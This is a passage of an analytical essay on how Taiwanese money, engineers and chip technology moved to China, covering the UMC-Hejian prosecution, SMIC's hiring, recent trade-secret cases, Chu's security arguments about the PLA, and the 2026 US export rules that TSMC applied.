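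The Ministry of Economic Affairs separately fined UMC NT$5 million, and the company said in February that it would appeal, according to Lam's *UMC to appeal MOEA's NT$5 million fine*. The fine was worth about US$155,000, roughly half of Hsu's bail. A new 8-inch fab cost around NT$35 billion in 2002, about 7,000 times the fine. Even a company certain to be caught could have treated such a fine as a minor expense.

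The criminal case was a more serious threat because executives faced up to five years in prison. It seems to have frightened other companies. By Mok's account, Realtek's shareholders pulled out of Actions because they feared an inquiry like UMC's. But Shen reported in *Former UMC execs found not guilty in Hejian case retrial* that the Taiwan High Court found Tsao and Hsuan not guilty of illegal investment in Hejian in a September 2010 retrial. UMC later became Hejian's owner, much as Tsao had hoped.

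### SMIC and the engineers

Taiwan's government had less power over SMIC than over Hejian. Richard Chang, who grew up in Taiwan and had worked for Texas Instruments, founded SMIC in 2000 as a Cayman Islands company with its operations in Shanghai. He had been president of a Taiwanese foundry that TSMC bought the same year. Tsao complained in his letter that TSMC had overpaid for the foundry and that Chang had used some of the money to start SMIC. SMIC raised capital from private investors in Taiwan and the United States and from state-linked investors in China and Singapore.

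Chang cited his American citizenship as a reason not to follow Taipei's investment rules, according to Mok's account of Chu's book. Whether or not the argument was legally sound, it was a practical problem for the ministry. Under the 2002 procedure, the ministry could threaten a Taiwanese company's permit and its business at home, but SMIC had not asked for a permit and its main business was in China. Officials could pursue any Taiwanese shareholders they could identify, but that would not close the fab.

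SMIC drew on Taiwan mainly for staff. Newspapers reported that more than 300 engineers had left TSMC for SMIC, but industry sources told Chase and colleagues that the number was closer to 100. According to these sources, most were young engineers who wanted faster promotion or stock options, and only one was a senior manager. Chu counted about 650 Taiwanese at SMIC in 2005, which is consistent with the lower figure because many could have come from other companies or joined later.

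Some engineers may also have brought trade secrets with them. One TSMC employee allegedly emailed details of its 12-inch manufacturing process to SMIC between November 2000 and January 2001, then went to work there as a consultant. TSMC also sued SMIC in the United States. In a 2009 settlement, SMIC agreed to pay TSMC US$200 million and give it about 10% of its shares. The cash alone was more than 1,000 times UMC's fine, so a private lawsuit raised the cost of using Taiwanese technology far more than the ministry's penalty did. However, TSMC could sue over stolen secrets and patents, but not simply because an engineer had changed jobs.

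In April 2002, the government began drafting a technology protection law that would have required scientists and engineers in certain industries to get permission before seeking work in China. Critics objected that this would restrict people's liberty, and one opposition politician called the plan "technological martial law". Lee Yuan-tseh, a Nobel laureate who headed Taiwan's national academy, told legislators that the requirement would be impossible to enforce because an engineer could fly to the United States and continue to China from there.

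Officials later said the job restrictions would cover only engineers who worked on photolithography, the step that prints circuits onto wafers. The legislature still failed to pass the bill before its session ended in June 2003. TSMC and UMC wanted the government to concentrate on unauthorised transfers of technology and leave people free to move. This suited both companies, which needed to recruit engineers and might want to send some to China themselves. The distinction was also sensible, because a stolen file can be evidence in court, but engineers can't easily leave their general experience behind when they change jobs.

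### Recruitment in 2025 and 2026

Chinese companies now recruit inside Taiwan, sometimes through front companies. ISDP (2025), a Swedish research institute, lists talent poaching and shell companies among China's ways of acquiring Taiwanese technology. In August 2026 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it had searched 64 locations and interviewed 114 people in an inquiry into 17 Chinese-funded companies. The companies had allegedly hidden their Chinese backers while opening unauthorised operations or recruiting staff illegally, according to BSS's *Taiwan probes 17 China-funded firms over high-tech talent poaching* (2026). On 1 October prosecutors sought 18 months in prison for a man accused of running an unregistered office for a Chinese chip company, according to Focus Taiwan's *Man indicted for running unregistered office for Chinese chip firm* (2026).

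In the early 2000s, Taiwanese investors hid the money they sent to China to build fabs. Chinese investors are now allegedly doing almost the reverse, hiding the money they send to Taiwan, where a small office is enough to hire engineers. An office costs far less than a fab and is easier to replace, so closing one probably does less damage to the company behind it.

Other recent cases involve secrets as well as jobs. Prosecutors indicted a former senior engineer at Nanya, a Taiwanese memory-chip maker, for secretly filming confidential information, allegedly to get a well-paid job in China (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-Nanya engineer indicted for illegally obtaining confidential data* (2026)). In July they charged a former TSMC deputy manager with copying 21 confidential documents (James, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (2026)). The manager allegedly planned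 to start a company in China with a partner from Hong Kong. Prosecutors asked for seven years in prison, and TSMC recovered all the copies, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Taiwan's TSMC Trade Secrets Saga* (2026).

These are accusations, and the acquittals of Tsao and Hsuan are a reason to treat them cautiously. A rise in prosecutions may also mean that investigators are looking harder. None of the cases includes a headcount to compare with Chu's for 2005, so they can't show whether the flow of people has grown or shrunk.

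Know-how can also spread from the plants that Taipei approved. Local engineers who train at TSMC's fabs in Songjiang or Nanjing can join a Chinese competitor, and a crackdown on recruiters in Taiwan won't stop them. Mok thinks the approved fabs made only a moderate direct contribution to training, because TSMC and UMC had so few fabs in China. He says China gained most from experienced engineers who left the two companies and set up new foundries there.

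## What Chu says followed for security, and how it looks now

Chu thinks Taiwan's weak control over the migration mattered because China gained military potential along with a commercial industry. In *Controlling the Uncontrollable*, she argues that profit-seeking companies created "multi-layered strategic challenges" for Taiwan and the United States. She analyses four strands: the industrial base; dual-use technology and the foreign supply of critical chips; China's institutional reforms and perceptions; and the "Taiwan factor".

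### The four strands

The concern about the industrial base is that when chip production moves to China, the PLA gains potential suppliers, and the country that loses the fabs may lose some of its own. In her later work, Chu cites a 2005 warning from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that the movement of chipmaking abroad threatened the American military's supply of trustworthy chips.

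Chip-making is a dual-use technology. A fab that makes chips for phones can often make them for radios or missiles with the same machines and staff, so a government can't easily let the civilian technology go abroad and keep the military technology at home. Also, if Taiwan or the United States came to depend on Chinese chips, Beijing could cut off the supply, or someone could tamper with the chips before delivery. Such dependence was a distant prospect in 2008, when China made only a small share of the world's chips, but it is more realistic now for the older kinds used in cars and industrial equipment.

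China's institutional reforms made it easier for civilian technology to reach the PLA. Under Mao, the chip industry existed mainly to serve the military. Civilian demand overtook military demand in the 1980s and early 1990s, according to ISDP's *From Military Dominance to Military-Civil Fusion*, and civilian companies then led in technology while the military became a more demanding customer. In 2005 China's defence-industry regulator issued rules on permits for weapons research and production, and in 2007 it published a guide for non-state companies seeking to take part. Chu's later article cites both. After such reforms, a commercial foundry with Taiwanese staff could become a military supplier without changing owners. By "perceptions" Chu presumably means the value that Chinese officials and strategists placed on civilian technology for military use.

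The possibility of a war over Taiwan makes all of this more dangerous. Beijing has never ruled out taking the island by force, and the United States might come to its defence. All three governments already plan for such a war. Better military electronics would help China fight it, and Taiwanese companies would have helped to equip China's forces.

The 2008 abstract mentions technological and defence security. In her summary of her 2013 book, Chu adds economic insecurity. She is also more specific about technology, worrying that China is closing the gap with its rivals and that someone could use chips themselves as a weapon, which she calls "chipping".

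Much of the summary is about a "prospect" or a "fear". Such claims are easier to defend than claims about harm already done, because fear of a cut in supply can be reasonable even if the cut never comes.

### From Taiwanese resources to Chinese military chips

In the Journal of Strategic Studies, Chu goes further and says that the flow of resources from Taiwan to organisations linked to the PLA "has improved the PLA's capabilities, including for Trojan Horse attacks". This is a claim about something that has already happened, so it needs more evidence than a warning does.

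Chu cites both Chinese technical and official material and Western research, including handbooks on quality control for military components, a 2003 report on Chinese chip design companies, and a 2020 report on SMIC by James Mulvenon, who co-wrote *Shanghaied?* with two others. She also cites a notice from Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics, a chip designer, about a national defence technology prize for "Shenwei I". The prize is good evidence that a commercial chip company had a connection with defence work, but it doesn't show where the chip was made or whether anyone from Taiwan helped.

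To get from Taiwan's chip industry to a stronger PLA, the argument needs four things to be true:

1. Taiwanese money, people or technology reached a Chinese chip organisation.
2. That organisation worked for the PLA or supplied it.
3. The Taiwanese help gave the PLA better chips, or gave it the same chips sooner.
4. Those chips improved its weapons or its ability to tamper with other people's hardware.

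Researchers can document the connections between Taiwan, the Chinese organisation and the PLA, using evidence such as Chu's count of Taiwanese staff at SMIC. *Star Hostage* (2025) provides newer evidence from a database of people who have moved between TSMC's fabs in China and those of leading Chinese companies. The United States has sanctioned some of those companies for breaking export controls or providing technology to the PLA. It also restricted exports to SMIC in December 2020 because of the company's alleged dealings with China's military industry, though SMIC denies making chips for the military.

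Chu mostly infers the effect on chips and weapons. An engineer from Taiwan may have worked on a production line for phone chips while a different part of the company dealt with the PLA. Even if the same line made both phone and military chips, it would be hard to say how much worse the military chips would have been without that engineer. China keeps most of the relevant information secret, so the lack of direct proof isn't strong evidence against Chu, but it does mean that "has improved" is a judgement about what probably happened.

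The small size of the military market makes her inference more plausible. *How Military-Civil Fusion Steps Up China's Semiconductor Industry*, from Stanford University's DigiChina project, puts the PLA's projected peak spending on chips at US$853 million, while China imports more than US$300 billion of chips a year. SMIC could quickly make enough chips for the military, though not for the whole country. A modest improvement at one commercial foundry might therefore have been quite useful to the PLA.

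The same figures also suggest that China could have met much of this demand without a commercial foundry. Chu cites a 2007 notice from a research institute of China North Industries, an arms manufacturer, saying that five of the institute's own chips had passed their final design tests. The PLA evidently had some suppliers of its own, so Taiwanese help would have mattered most for chips that they couldn't make well or in large enough numbers.

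A further difficulty is the hardware Trojan, a hidden, deliberate change to a chip that could make it fail or leak information. Buyers have trouble finding one because they usually test whether a chip does its job, and a tampered chip may work normally until the attacker makes use of the change. A country with a stronger chip industry has more people who could make such a change, but the altered chip still has to end up in a system worth attacking, which depends on what foreign buyers purchase and how they check it. Chu's claim is about China's capability, so it can hold even if no such attack has taken place.

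### Would China have got there anyway?

China had many other ways to get older chip technology. The Hoover Institution's *China’s Lagging Techno-Nationalism* describes how China hired expatriates, courted foreign capital and pursued foreign intellectual property legally and illegally. Its entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 and its large consumer market also helped. Even without Taiwanese fabs, Chinese companies could have licensed older processes from abroad.

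Taiwan's engineers were harder to replace than licensed technology. A licence gives a company the instructions for a process, but someone still has to get it working reliably. Taiwan had an unusual number of engineers who had run foundries and could train Chinese staff in Mandarin. Chu's training figures suggest that they contributed a lot. China would probably have reached the same technology without them, but later.

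Nobody knows how much longer China's chip industry would have taken to develop without Taiwanese help, and any judgment of the harm depends heavily on the length of that delay. A two-year delay in 2005 would hardly matter to the PLA of 2026, but a ten-year delay might. Taiwan's share of the credit has probably shrunk since 2005, because the industry now also owes a good deal to state funding. Chu described three major rounds of Chinese government funding for chip companies between 2014 and 2023, according to *China and the global semiconductor industry*, a summary of a February 2024 seminar from Jesus College, Cambridge.

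Taiwan's continued lead at the most advanced nodes is a second reason to doubt the harm. Chu accepts that lead, and said at the same seminar that China lagged behind its competitors in technology and efficiency and faced "an uphill battle" for self-reliance. Douglas Fuller, also on the panel, was more impressed and said that China could make 5-nanometre chips despite American export controls. Even so, Taiwan has kept the top of the market, so the narrowing gap that worried Chu in 2013 has done less damage there than she might have expected.

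The lead is less reassuring for defence. Weapons take years to develop and stay in service for decades, so many of them run on old chips. TSMC's ability to make much finer chips doesn't help Taiwan against a missile that needs only a 90-nanometre one. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main exception. Most leading AI chips use processes of 7 nanometres or smaller, so Taiwan's lead gives it and its allies something valuable to withhold.

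Mok criticizes Chu for neglecting the state's role and prefers theories in which the government had its own reasons for letting companies go to China. In one, by the political economist Christopher Dent, East Asian governments formed an "adaptive partnership" with international companies and accepted liberal policies where these helped domestic companies compete. Access to the Chinese market could then count as a gain for economic security. In another, by Fuller, Taiwan's policy-makers accepted some dependence on foreigners in return for stronger companies at home.

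These theories explain the permits well. TSMC got its fab in Songjiang after promising much larger investments in Taiwan, which looks more like a bargain than a loss of control. The theories also make the claim of harm less certain, since some of what Taiwan gave away may have made TSMC stronger. But they don't explain Hejian as well, because a government content with the migration would have had little reason to raid UMC's offices and prosecute its former chairman. Mok also concedes that Fuller's explanation does little to address wider security, Chu's main concern.

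The disagreement matters for policy. If Taipei was lenient by choice, it could have been stricter, and the industry was less "uncontrollable" than Chu's title implies.

### Whose rules do companies follow now?

Export controls offer a newer test of Chu's thesis, though she didn't make this test herself, because she published her studies of the migration before most of the controls were introduced. The controls restrict the sale of chips and technology to Chinese customers, whereas Taiwan's older rules restricted investment in Chinese fabs. The most important controls are American, but they apply to TSMC in Taiwan because they cover chips that foreign companies make with American machines or software, and an advanced fab can't easily do without either.

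Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was the first big case. It was one of TSMC's largest customers in 2019, and Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, told the Cambridge seminar that it had overtaken Apple. He said Taiwan's chip industry had been happy to build one supply chain for China and another for everyone else, but within a year Huawei was no longer a market for Taiwanese companies. Duchâtel called this a strategic choice by Taiwan to support American policy. TSMC itself had little choice, because defying Washington would have put its machines and its American customers at risk.

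TSMC's chips reached Huawei anyway. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made chip in one of Huawei's AI processors. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer that had reportedly ordered a matching chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei.

This resembles the indirect routes that Chu's interviewees described, except that here a customer seems to have hidden the real buyer from TSMC. Still, a foundry earns money from every order it accepts, so it has a reason not to question its customers closely unless the law requires it.

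In June 2025, Taipei added Huawei and SMIC to its export-control list. Taiwanese companies have since needed a government permit to send strategic goods to either of them. The United States had listed Huawei about six years earlier, in May 2019, and SMIC about four and a half years earlier, in December 2020. In 2026, Taipei was also planning to align its controls with American rules on AI chips.

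In June 2026 two US senators, one from each party, urged the Trump administration to stop foundries such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, according to Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026). The week before, the administration had moved to stop these subsidiaries from buying finished chips like Nvidia's.

A much broader American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Until then TSMC could check the computing power and other features of certain Chinese designs and decide for itself that they fell outside the controls. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the new rule ended this option for the affected customers. Their advanced chips now need an American licence unless an exception applies. Washington's list of approved chip designers includes Nvidia,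 Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek, but no company from mainland China.

TSMC reacted almost immediately, and by 20 November it had ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer had an American licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Chinese designers could generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but not with advanced packaging or the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. TSMC also wanted closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders and shipping routes, including for orders that came through Taiwan, Europe or South-east Asia. Those checks are sensible, given how Huawei apparently got its chip.

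The rule affects more than AI. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, notes that a foundry can no longer rely on the specifications a customer gives it, and that chips for phones, televisions and cars may be affected too. TSMC is therefore giving up some ordinary business to comply with a foreign country's law.

All this is hard to reconcile with the strongest reading of Chu's thesis, that no government can control a globalised chip industry. TSMC changed its conduct within about a day of the November rule. UMC, by contrast, helped Hejian for years and got only a small fine from the Ministry of Economic Affairs. Washington can threaten a foundry with far harsher penalties. A narrower reading, that Taipei alone could not control its companies, is much easier to defend.

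One source told Reuters that some Chinese designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect in November, although Reuters could not verify how. If TSMC had checked and cleared those designs under the old procedure, the orders were legal, and they would be evidence that the old rule was loose, not of the evasion that Chu described.

TSMC's sales to Chinese customers now follow Washington's rules much more closely than Taipei's. Taipei still decides whether TSMC may build a fab in China, and in 2016 it let the company take a 16-nanometre process to Nanjing. Ten years later, many Chinese designers need US permission to order chips of that generation from TSMC. If Washington relaxed its rule, Taiwan would need its own controls to stop those orders, which is a good reason for Taipei to write similar limits into Taiwanese law.
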